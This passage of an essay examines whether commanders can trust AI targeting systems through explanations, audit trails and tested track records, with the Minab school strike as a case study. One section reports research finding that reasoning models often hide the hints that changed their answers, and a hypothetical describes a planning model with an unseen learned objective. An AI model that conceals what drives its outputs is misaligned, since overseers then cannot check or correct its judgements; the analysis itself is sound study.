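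Petrov had good but inconclusive reasons to think the alarm was false. His gut feeling might explain how he got from those reasons to a decision within minutes, but nobody else could check it, and another officer might have felt just as strongly that the attack was real. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, and he believed that anyone else on that shift would have raised the alarm. If he was right, a superior who predicted his behaviour from that of other officers would have been wrong, even though they all had the same kind of mind.

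### Errors that nobody would expect

The way software fails strengthens the case for shared cognitive architecture. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on rotated three-dimensional computer models of familiar objects. The classifiers easily recognised the objects in their usual positions but got 97 per cent of the possible positions wrong. One classifier labelled a yellow school bus, seen from unusual angles, as a punching bag and as a snowplough, with high confidence. A person might mistake an overturned bus for a lorry, but hardly for a punching bag. Classifiers have improved since then, but a blast can leave vehicles at angles that are rare in training images.

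Language models have strange weaknesses of their own. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev et al., 2025) reports that adding an irrelevant sentence to mathematics problems, which mentioned that cats sleep for most of their lives, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. A commander knows that noise or bad news may distract an analyst, but would not think to remove a harmless remark from a report before a model summarised it.

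These examples support Hill's objection, discussed earlier, that software's hidden processes can produce errors no person would make. They don't show that software errors are unpredictable. Once engineers know that a detector fails on overturned vehicles, they can test for this and warn users. But someone has to discover each such weakness, whereas the commander already knew that tired people make mistakes before he met the analyst.

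### Whether overseers can know what a system is aiming at

The neuroscientist Uri Maoz thinks software is too strange for humans to oversee. In *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra* (2026), he calls it an illusion that people can intervene in an AI-based war, because nobody fully understands how the systems work inside. *Measure what the machine does not what it means*, a reply to Maoz on the forum LessWrong, reports that he considers the debate about keeping humans in the loop a distraction from what he calls an "intention gap", in which the person who approves a recommendation can see what the system proposes but cannot know its aim.

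Suppose a planning model has learned to disrupt enemy supplies and proposes striking a bridge at eight in the morning. The commander sees a lawful target and a reasonable hour, but not that the model's score rises with the number of vehicles on the bridge, most of which are civilian at that hour. Checking that the bridge is a military objective would not reveal how the model scores the strike.

Maoz's premise is not controversial among developers. AFP's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, as writing that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". But an analyst's intentions are hidden too, so Maoz needs something like shared cognitive architecture to explain why they are less of a problem. A plausible explanation is that the commander knows the usual range of human motives. For example, an analyst may want to impress him or go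 home early, and he can watch for signs of either.

One could also reply that software has no intentions to know. Wood and Rebera (2026) maintain in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that machines only execute processes and do not decide or choose. The problem largely remains even if we describe software this way. Engineers can look up the goal they trained the bridge model for, but they may not know that it has learned to use traffic as a measure of success. They could find out by giving the model the same bridge with different amounts of civilian traffic and comparing the scores.

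The LessWrong reply connects Maoz's warning with a US strike on a school. A preliminary military investigation concluded that the strike relied on outdated intelligence, although open satellite imagery would have shown a sports field beside the building. If that is right, the strike is a poor example of an intention gap, because outdated data can lead to an attack on a school even when everyone knows what the software is for.

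### Displays of which features mattered

Explanations could partly substitute for a shared cognitive architecture if they showed a commander what an output depended on. To do this, they would have to be faithful, which means identifying the factors that actually produced the output. A merely plausible explanation gives factors that could have produced it, like the reasons people gave in the photograph experiment.

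Many methods of explainable AI produce feature-importance displays. For an image, software can cover one patch at a time and measure how far the score falls. Suppose the lorry detector gives 0.87 for the whole image, 0.52 when the software covers the cab and 0.85 when it covers the shadow. The cab's importance is then 0.87 − 0.52 = 0.35, and the shadow's is 0.02. The software shows these numbers as a heatmap, with the cab in red.

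For a model that scores buildings from a list of facts, engineers often calculate Shapley values, a method from game theory. A fact's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over every order in which one could add the facts. Suppose a building scores as follows:

| Facts given to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Night deliveries only | 0.5 |
| Intercepted call only | 0.4 |
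| Both | 0.9 |

The deliveries raise the score by 0.3 if the engineer adds them first and by 0.5 if she adds them second, so their value is the average, 0.4. The call raises it by 0.2 if she adds it first and by 0.4 if she adds it second, so its value is 0.3. The two values add up to the whole rise of 0.7. But they don't show that the two facts raise the score by more together than the 0.5 they would add separately. An analyst would want to know this if both facts came from the same informer.

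Such displays come from measurements on the model itself, so they are less open to invention than a person's account of her motives, but they can still be useless. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, describes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which software produced two heatmaps for a photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a flute. The heatmaps looked very similar. They showed which parts of the picture mattered, but not why those parts would suggest a husky or a flute.

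Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, warn that the explainability of object detectors often degrades when new images differ from the training data. If a headquarters moves from desert to forest, its detectors might therefore become less accurate and their explanations less useful at the same time.

### A language model's written reasoning

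Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The model computes each new word from the words before it, so these steps can affect the answer. But nothing forces the model to write down everything that affects the answer.

Researchers measure the omissions with a method like that of the word-pair experiment. They ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the answer switches to A, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

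In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so an officer should not assume that longer reasoning is more candid. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) reported a rate of 59 per cent for R1 and only 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning.

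The two results for R1 differ by 20 percentage points, probably because the researchers used different hints and questions. A supplier therefore could not quote a single faithfulness rate for a model. Both papers also tested models from early 2025 or before, so a headquarters would have to repeat the test on the model it uses now, with hints that resemble its own work. For example, it could add "the commander believes this is an ammunition store" to a file and see whether the assessment changes and, if so, whether the model's reasoning cites the added sentence.

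The models' explanations mentioned what had influenced their answers more often than those of Nisbett and Wilson's students, who almost never mentioned the word pairs, although a professor's opinion is a more noticeable cue than "ocean–moon". These results give some support to the parity argument, since neither people's explanations nor models' reliably include what influenced their answers. Incomplete reasoning can still help people monitor a model for misbehaviour, because it sometimes reveals a plan that the final answer does not. It is much less useful as proof that an assessment rests only on the reasons given.

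Kovite cites researchers in the Pentagon's explainable-AI programme who consider it unethical to increase users' trust with a simplified description whose limitations they cannot understand. A fluent paragraph of reasoning shown beside a target nomination could easily become such a description.

### Interpretable models and Wood's doubts

Engineers can avoid unfaithful explanations by building an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to follow directly. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable* discusses the usual example, in which a rule-based medical model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true of the records, but only because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Anyone who read the rule could see that treating these patients as low-risk would be dangerous, whereas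 a neural network could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

A targeting model could learn a similar falsehood. If patrols had only ever searched compounds near main roads, the records would contain weapons finds only there, and the model might score remote compounds as harmless. An analyst who could read that rule would probably recognise that it reflected where the patrols had searched.

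Interpretable models can be less accurate. Nautilus reports that when the researcher Dmitry Malioutov offered an insurance company an accurate neural network and a less accurate set of rules, the company chose the rules because its staff found them easier to relate to. That is not a very good reason by itself, but the choice makes sense if people who can follow the rules catch more errors than the simpler model adds.

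Intelligence staff also want explanations because they have to pass their conclusions on to others. Jason Matheny, then director of the US intelligence community's research agency, told Scientific American that defence analysts, when asked whether they would use a new model, were enthusiastic provided they could explain it to a decision-maker such as the secretary of defence. They did not want to be left suspecting that a warning about North Korea was wrong without knowing why.

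Lindelauf and Meerveld, of the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, want military models to be transparent and interpretable to the people who use them. Their example is planning software that learns users' preferences by trial and error, which often assumes that a small change in the inputs will cause only a small change in the outcome. That may hold for fuel consumption, but it fails when one more kilometre brings an aircraft within range of a missile battery. An officer who knows about the assumption can tell when to be suspicious of the result, even if he could not reproduce the calculation.

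Wood accepts that explanations help engineers design systems and find faults, but doubts that they do much for people using those systems in combat. A short explanation may leave out the factor that caused the mistake, and users under fire would not have time to read a long one. Explanations might also lead commanders to think that any officer with general training can handle any system, or become a formality before deployment. Wood would rather have people train with one particular system until they know its habits, as dog handlers do with their animals. He cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. He blames poor teamwork among the crew and with their equipment, and thinks an explainable system would not have prevented it.

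Wood's argument is persuasive for a crew with a few minutes to identify an aircraft, but it applies less well to an analyst who has a day to prepare a nomination and must write down the grounds for it. She could use even a partial explanation as a list of things to check, as another officer could have used Petrov's remark about the radars. If a display shows that a building's score depends mostly on one intercepted call, she can find out who made the call. How much time she has depends on the headquarters, and at the pace the US Army hopes to reach, her situation would be closer to that of Wood's crew. Experiments would have to test whether explanations improve officers' choices in practice.

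Wood and Rebera add that experienced people notice morally important details that no rule captures. They imagine a system that flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a guard who looks at the footage and sees that the man has no weapon. The guard can correct the error without an explanation from the system because he can see what it got wrong. An analyst could do the same with a hay cart labelled as a lorry, but not with a score that a model computed from thousands of phone records.

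Familiarity also takes time, and software changes quickly. Wood and Rebera themselves point out that developers may replace a model within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed it. Users may likewise lose a model before they have learned how it behaves.

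## What an audit trail can and cannot show

Users who lose a model before they have learned how it behaves can still keep a record of what it did. An audit trail is a record, made at the time, of the data, software version, outputs and human decisions behind a judgement. Analysts also leave a record, mainly in their reports, and the rules for those reports are a useful standard for software.

### What analysts have to write down

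The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, sets standards for their analysts in Intelligence Community Directive 203. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the agencies' public website, the standards date from 2007 and were revised in 2015 and 2023.

ODNI's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires an analyst to describe her sources, including their age and whether they are still current. She must state how likely her conclusion is and explain what makes it uncertain. She must distinguish the intelligence from her assumptions and judgements, and explain what would follow if an important assumption were wrong. She should also assess plausible alternatives. She chooses likelihood terms from a fixed list, in which "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" 80 to 95 per cent. She may not put a likelihood and a confidence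 level in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the probability of an event with the strength of her grounds for judging it.

A report on the warehouse might then read: "This building is likely an ammunition store. Drone footage shows men unloading crates each night from 9 to 11 May. We assume the crates hold ammunition because the same lorry visited a known depot in April. If the crates hold something else, the building may be a commercial store." A commander who reads this can ask for the evidence that it was the same lorry.

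The agencies also grade finished reports against the standards, and an independent official, the ombuds, hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. But the graders have only the text, so they can check that the report mentions a commercial store but not whether the analyst took the possibility seriously or added it to satisfy the rule after she had made up her mind. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), guidance from Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, adds that experts hold some of their knowledge as intuition, which is hard to express in logical terms. The way the men lifted the crates may have first made her think of ammunition, and she may never have written that down. The word-pair experiment suggests that even she may be unaware of other influences.

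Directive 203 therefore gives the commander claims he can check but leaves out much of how the analyst reached them. It applies to intelligence agencies and allows for short deadlines, so a target file that a headquarters prepares itself may contain much less.

### A record for software, item by item

The US Defense Department's principle that its AI should be "traceable" calls for auditable methods, data sources and design documents. This mostly concerns how engineers build a system, so a contractor could satisfy it without keeping any record of what an officer saw on a particular night. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the German sensor maker Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, uses the word more broadly. It connects traceability with who is responsible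 for a wrong decision, and so includes monitoring, auditing and logging.

What to log depends on what investigators will need to find out. Suppose that aircraft destroy the warehouse on 12 May and kill a night watchman, and that the building turns out to have held irrigation pumps. An adequate record of the nomination might look like this:

| Item | Entry for the warehouse | Question it answers |
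|---|---|---|
| Source data, with dates | Drone film, 9–11 May; intercepted call, 10 May; database entry "army depot", last review 2021 | Was the evidence current? |
| Software and model version | Building-scoring model 4.2, in use since 8 May | Had the headquarters tested this version? |
| Settings | A named officer lowered the nomination threshold from 0.85 to 0.75 on 9 May | Would the building have made the list under the usual setting? |
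| Query | "Probable ammunition stores within 10 km of the bridge" | What did the staff ask for? |
| Output, with confidence | Score 0.81, fourth of 31 buildings | How strong was the recommendation? |
| What the user saw | The word "High" in a red box, with source dates behind a link | Could the analyst have noticed the old entry? |
| Time spent | File open for 95 seconds; no click on the link | How much checking could she have done? |
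| Changes made | Analyst deleted "possible" before "ammunition store" | Who made the claim stronger? |
| Approving person | Commander's name, time of approval and the page he read | Who accepted the nomination, and on what information? |

Investigators could reconstruct most of the night from these entries. The building was on the list only because an officer had lowered the threshold three days earlier. Part of the evidence was a five-year-old database record, and the analyst would have seen its age only by opening a link. She then removed the only word that expressed doubt, and the commander approved a page without it.

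Designers could easily leave what the user saw out of the audit trail, since the software stores the number 0.81 and generates the word "High" only when someone opens the file. An investigator who has only the stored number might assume that the analyst saw it. The time entry can also mislead, because she may have studied the film earlier on another terminal or left the file open while she answered the telephone.

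Investigators need more than a sequence of events to assign fault. An analyst who reviewed a file for 95 seconds may have been careless if standing orders required ten minutes and she had that long. But if her superior gave her an hour to review 40 files, she had an average of 90 seconds for each and spent more than that on this one. The software probably doesn't log the orders, the training records or the night's workload, and investigators would need all three to decide whether to blame her, her superior, the officer who changed the threshold or whoever designed the screen. They would have to decide separately whether anyone broke the law.

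The reasons for the judgement are even harder to recover. The table doesn't show why the model scored the building at 0.81, and if a language model had supplied written reasons, they might not be the real ones. Investigators can ask the analyst why she deleted "possible", but her answer may be sincere and still wrong.

### Running the case again

An investigator can rerun the same model on the stored inputs with one changed and compare the scores. If she removes the old "army depot" entry and the score falls from 0.81 to 0.44, she knows that without the entry the building would have scored below even the lowered threshold. She can't run this test on the analyst, who has seen the entry and now also knows about the pumps. She could give a colleague the file without the entry, but the colleague might answer differently for reasons unrelated to the entry.

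Anneken and colleagues describe an imaginary system for submarines that cannot classify a fishing boat as civilian or military because the boat's harpoon raises the military score. An investigator with the stored image could paint out the harpoon to test its effect on the score, much as engineers cover patches of an image to make a heatmap.

However, changing one input at a time can mislead. Suppose a patrol's report had copied the words "army depot" from the database. The score might fall only to 0.78 without the database entry and 0.79 without the report, but to 0.40 without both. Someone who tested them separately would conclude that neither mattered much. She needs a record of where each document got its information to know that she should remove them together. Even a large drop shows only that the score depended on the entry. She would still have to find out why the model gave so much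 weight to a five-year-old entry. Old entries in its training data may have usually been right.

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same file can produce a recommendation to strike on one run and a request for more evidence on the next. Suppose the investigator runs the original file 100 times and gets 62 recommendations to strike, then changes the date of one source and gets 58 in another 100 runs. The standard error of the difference is √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.58 × 0.42/100) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points, so chance could easily account for a gap of 4. A fall to 20 would be strong evidence that the date mattered. She would then know how the model tends to respond to such a file, but not why it gave the answer the staff used. If the headquarters also stores the random numbers behind each answer, engineers can often repeat the run, although small differences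 in how processors order their arithmetic may still change a word.

Repeating a case also requires the original model. Testing one of Claude's recommendations from February on the models that have since replaced it would mean examining software that had no part in the recommendation. A headquarters can keep its own copy of an open-weight model, but for a model that runs on the supplier's computers, it would need a contract requiring the supplier to keep old versions.

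Some of the data may also be gone. Cameras may record over old footage, and a clerk who corrects the database after a strike erases the misleading entry unless the system saves earlier versions. A log of detections omits any lorries the detector missed, so investigators need the raw footage to find them. The log also won't include information that someone knew but entered in a different system, as happened with a school in southern Iran.

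### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). UN and Iranian officials put the toll at 168 or more, according to Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. The school had been inside the compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

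The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump has suggested that Iran was to blame. But within days of the strike, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that US military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

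Many people at first suspected that AI was to blame for the strike on the school in Minab, Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed those who maintain target lists. US Central Command keeps a list of fixed targets that analysts have compiled over decades, and the compound was probably on it. Reviewers would normally look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and could send a doubtful one for computer analysis of old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. An internet search could have revealed the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings.

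The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official targeting database, known as MIDB. The wrong entry stayed in MIDB for years, even though staff reviewed the building several more times. MIDB dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual entry. In 2020, Congress's audit office described MIDB's deficiencies as long-standing. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

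Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry later said that Central Command staff loaded the site into Maven under its old classification, and that it appeared among the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists once took hours, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. The officials said that some staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information, though it is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and one person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies.

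Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, another possible safeguard, by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the school. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and might not have caught the mistake.

The rival explanations can both be true. People left a wrong label in a database, and other people then relied on software to notice it. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the original error, and a model that compared recent images with old ones might well have spotted the football pitch. That is a reason to use software to check for changes, but it does not show that staff used Maven properly in February. The evidence of over-reliance is still fairly thin, since it comes from unnamed officials whose accounts reached the public mainly through Bloomberg. Haste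 cannot be the whole explanation, because reviewers had failed to correct the entry in the years before the war.

The official inquiry has not publicly resolved the matter. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reports that a general from outside Central Command took charge of it in March. He reportedly submitted his investigation in April, and in June Central Command was still reviewing it. In July, CNN reported a delay, but other outlets differ on what was delayed. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* refers to an intelligence review, while Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, refers to the last phase of a full investigation in *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026). Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, so there may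 be two inquiries at different stages.

By mid-October, Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft bills in both houses of Congress included provisions to force its release. On 22 November, a Russian regional site still described the causes as undisclosed (72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026)).

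### What a complete record of Minab would settle

With a full record of the nomination, investigators could answer several questions that now depend on anonymous sources. They could establish whether Maven ranked the school highly through its own calculation or carried it over from a list that people had already ranked. They could also check whether the screen displayed the age of the imagery, whether anyone opened a newer image, and whether the commander ordered target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping vetting for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable".

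Engineers might be able to test the claim about over-reliance by running the case again. They could load the site into February's version of Maven, with the old classification and a recent satellite image, and see whether any warning appeared. If that version had no function for detecting stale data, the staff were expecting a warning it could not give, and someone should have told them so. If it had such a function and it failed, Palantir's defence would look much weaker.

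Maven's log would not include the analyst's 2019 remark, because the remark never reached the targeting data. An investigator who looked only at that log would find an old entry and no sign that anyone had questioned it. The record of a nomination therefore also has to cover the databases behind the software, including the tools where analysts leave comments.

The log also would not show why staff expected Maven to catch old information. They may have got the idea from a training course, a salesman or one another. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users' understanding of such tools often differs from the contract, and investigators would have to ask the staff what they understood. No one could rerun the night with a civilian-harm team of ten and several more hours to see whether a person would have noticed the school. A record of what commanders did also cannot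 settle whether the failure went beyond negligence, because that depends partly on what they should have done.

### Reports that a model helped to write

Audit trails become harder to interpret when a language model writes part of an analyst's report. Suppose a model drafts the sentence "This building is likely an ammunition store" and the analyst leaves it unchanged. Under Directive 203 the commander should read "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, but perhaps nobody estimated one. If an investigator repeated the drafting request 50 times and got "likely" in 30 drafts, "very likely" in 12 and "roughly even chance" in 8, the level of confidence stated in the report would have depended partly on chance.

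A model can satisfy other parts of the directive just as superficially. It can write a fluent paragraph about alternative explanations that no person has considered, and graders who see only the finished report might approve of it. An analyst who writes such a paragraph as a formality still has to think of an alternative, but can accept the model's version without any thought.

Labels can help readers tell how a report was produced. In 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, announced that the agency had begun to circulate some products that no person had worked on. The agency labels these products as machine-generated, so readers know that no analyst vouches for the wording. Reports that combine human and machine work are harder to label, because "written with AI assistance" could mean that a model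 corrected the spelling or that it supplied the main judgement.

An audit trail would be more informative if it marked the origin of each important judgement and kept the instructions to the model, its draft and the analyst's edits. Even then, if the analyst changed six words in a 400-word draft, investigators would not know whether she had checked the rest. Requiring her to open the source for each judgement and link to it would provide better evidence of checking, though a hurried analyst could open the sources without reading them.

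Machine-written text can also make weak evidence look stronger. A model's report on the warehouse, based on one intercepted call, goes into a database. A month later another model summarises the report, and an analyst finds two documents that agree. If the summary has lost its label or list of sources, she may count the same call twice. The label and the list of sources have to stay with the judgement whenever a person or a program copies it.

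## Trust based on tests, track record and cross-checks

A commander who cannot follow how a system reached its output may still know how often it has been right. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) argues that such a record can justify trust without any insight into the software. Andrew Hill holds a chair at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair is an Army officer. A different Hill criticised the double-standard argument.

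Their example comes from the American Civil War. In 1863 Ulysses Grant planned to take the Confederate city of Vicksburg from behind by marching his army deep into enemy territory without a supply line. His subordinate William Sherman thought the plan reckless, but he knew and trusted Grant and carried out his part in the campaign, which captured the city.

Hill and Blair expect AI to put commanders in Sherman's position. They argue that a program that searches billions of possibilities will find good plans that break the rules officers have learned, and that the more original a plan is, the harder officers will find it to understand. The program's explanations may sound plausible without reflecting how it chose the plan. Officers who insist on understanding would reject the best plans or act too late. The standard illustration is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In a game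 against the champion Lee Sedol, it made a move that experts first took for a mistake but that proved pivotal.

AlphaGo is a favourable case, because Go has fixed rules and every game has a known winner. Sherman had much less evidence about Grant. Even five wins in five campaigns would not have ruled out a general who loses 45 per cent of his campaigns, since such a general would win five in a row about once in 20 attempts (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Sherman probably trusted Grant less for his number of victories than for what he knew of Grant's judgement and character. Hill and Blair also chose Vicksburg knowing that the plan had worked, and an example in which a general cut his own supply line and lost his army would have supported the opposite lesson.

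Their argument is stronger for judgements that a system makes thousands of times and that engineers can check, such as whether a picture shows a lorry.

### How accurate human analysts are

A system's track record is useful to commanders only if they can compare it with an analyst's. However, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not track their own accuracy, so they don't know how good their forecasts are or in which direction they are biased.

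Canada is an exception. Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from real intelligence reports in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014). The forecasts came from two teams at Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat that covered the Middle East and Africa (Yirka, *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, 2014). In one example the researchers gave in Policy Options, an analyst thought it very unlikely, a 1 in 10 chance, that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months.

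Mandel and Barnes assessed the calibration and discrimination of Canadian analysts' forecasts. Forecasts are well calibrated if events that analysts call 10 per cent likely happen about 10 per cent of the time. They discriminate well if analysts give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. A forecaster who says "30 per cent chance of rain" every day, in a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, has perfect calibration and no discrimination. The Canadian analysts did very well on both. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, and everyone did better on easier questions. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* cites a finding that the forecasts explained 76 per cent of the variance in outcomes, which does not mean that 76 per cent of them were right.

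Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, call the Canadian study's results surprisingly good but warn against comparing them with earlier studies of experts, since the two may not be comparable. The same warning applies to targeting, because whether a country will go to war in the next six months is a very different question from what is in a warehouse tonight. The study shows that analysts can be accurate and can know how accurate they are, but it does not show how often a target nomination is correct.

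A fair comparison would put the same questions to people and software. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, did this with 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and three language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The models scored between 0.16 and 0.18, while the combined forecast of the site's users scored 0.08. The models date from around 2024, and a combined forecast usually beats a single person's, so the result is weak evidence about how one analyst would compare with a current model. But a headquarters could copy the design by asking its analysts and its software about several hundred buildings whose contents it already knows.

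### Why most names on a list can be wrong

Suppose that 30,000 of the 1,000,000 adults in a region are fighters. The base rate, the share of a population that really has the property someone is looking for, is then 3 per cent. A system that catches 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everybody else would sort the population like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
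| Fighters | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Others | 48,500 | 921,500 | 970,000 |
| Total | 75,500 | 924,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 27,000 of the 75,500 flagged people, or about 36 per cent, are fighters. Yet the system has classified 948,500 people correctly, so its supplier could truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy. A program that flagged nobody would be more accurate, at 97 per cent.

To make nine out of ten flags correct while still flagging 27,000 fighters, engineers would have to cut the wrong names from 48,500 to 3,000, or from 5 per cent of non-fighters to about 0.3 per cent. They could raise the threshold for a flag but would then miss more fighters. An error rate is also hard to interpret without its denominator. Officers reportedly accepted a 10 per cent error rate for Lavender, which would be serious even if it meant that 10 per cent of the listed names were wrong. If it meant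 that the system flagged 10 per cent of all civilians, most people on the list would be civilians.

Base rates affect human analysts too, but an analyst usually starts with a short list of people whom other intelligence already links to the enemy, rather than a whole population. If 500 of 1,000 people on such a list are fighters, the same system would flag 450 of the fighters and 25 of the others, so about 95 per cent of its flags would be correct. It could therefore work well for checking her list but very badly for searching a city. If a supplier tested it on a sample that was half fighters, about 95 per cent of its flags would be correct in the test, but only 36 per cent would be correct when an officer used it on the city.

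### How many tests are enough

Engineers also need enough tests to show that errors are rare. If a system errs with probability *p* on each independent case, its chance of getting *n* cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of 300 correct answers is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. So 300 trials without an error show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below 1 per cent, while 100 would show only that it is below about 3 per cent.

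Showing an error rate below one in 100 takes about 300 error-free trials, or about 470 if one error occurs. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free trials, and one in a million takes about three million. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

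The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred frames from a video of one parked lorry are closer to one trial than to 300, because a detector that recognises the lorry in one frame will almost certainly recognise it in the next. Engineers who want the same assurance for each combination of five kinds of terrain and four kinds of weather need 300 trials for each of the 20 combinations, or 6,000 in total.

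Software can be tested faster than an analyst. Engineers can run 6,000 labelled images through a detector in an afternoon, while an analyst might take years to make 300 nominations that somebody later checks. But an analyst keeps her record when she moves to a new headquarters, whereas a new software version has no record and needs retesting. Retesting is easy for a lorry detector but not for a language model that advises on open questions.

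### How war undermines a track record

A test result is a good guide to future cases only if those cases resemble the test cases. Lindsay (2023) points out that commercial AI succeeds in stable institutional conditions that may be missing in war. He expects armed forces to use AI mostly where they have established similar conditions. They would then be more likely to use it in a supply depot, for example, than in a city under siege.

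Early versions of Maven show how far performance can drop in new terrain and uncertain conditions. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of a report in The Intercept, relays figures from Katrina Manson's book on the programme. The first models' detection accuracy in such conditions was below 30 per cent, and at times below 10. Those models are long out of date, but testing only on familiar terrain would not have revealed the problem.

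Performance can also drop when the software works as before. If 20,000 of the 30,000 fighters leave the region and civilians take their place, the same system flags 9,000 fighters and 49,500 others. The share of correct flags falls from 36 to 15 per cent, although the system still flags 90 per cent of fighters and 5 per cent of other people.

An enemy can make a system fail more often than it did in tests, because he can choose which cases it sees. If a detector misses one lorry in 100 because of an unusual tarpaulin, an enemy who finds out can put that tarpaulin on every lorry. People fall for tricks too, but a trick that works on one copy of a model works on every copy, while analysts in different headquarters may not all miss the same thing.

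Finally, nobody may ever establish whether a strike hit the right target. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that US Africa Command has acknowledged killing six civilians in Somalia over all its years of operations, while Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, has recorded 103 suspected incidents with up to 170 civilian deaths. Judged by the official figure, a targeting system would have a nearly spotless record. Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Intercept (2019) that the military's claims that casualty reports are not credible "are themselves not credible". The command has since paused the casualty estimates it used to give reporters (Oladipo, 2026, *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*).

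The armed forces sometimes cannot tell which strikes involved a particular system. In February 2024 the United States hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that Maven had helped identify them, as Airwars recounts. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) identifies a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, as a civilian who died in those strikes. Central Command later said it "did not know" about the use of AI. Without that information, nobody can tell whether his death belongs in Maven's track record.

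### Maven in Somalia

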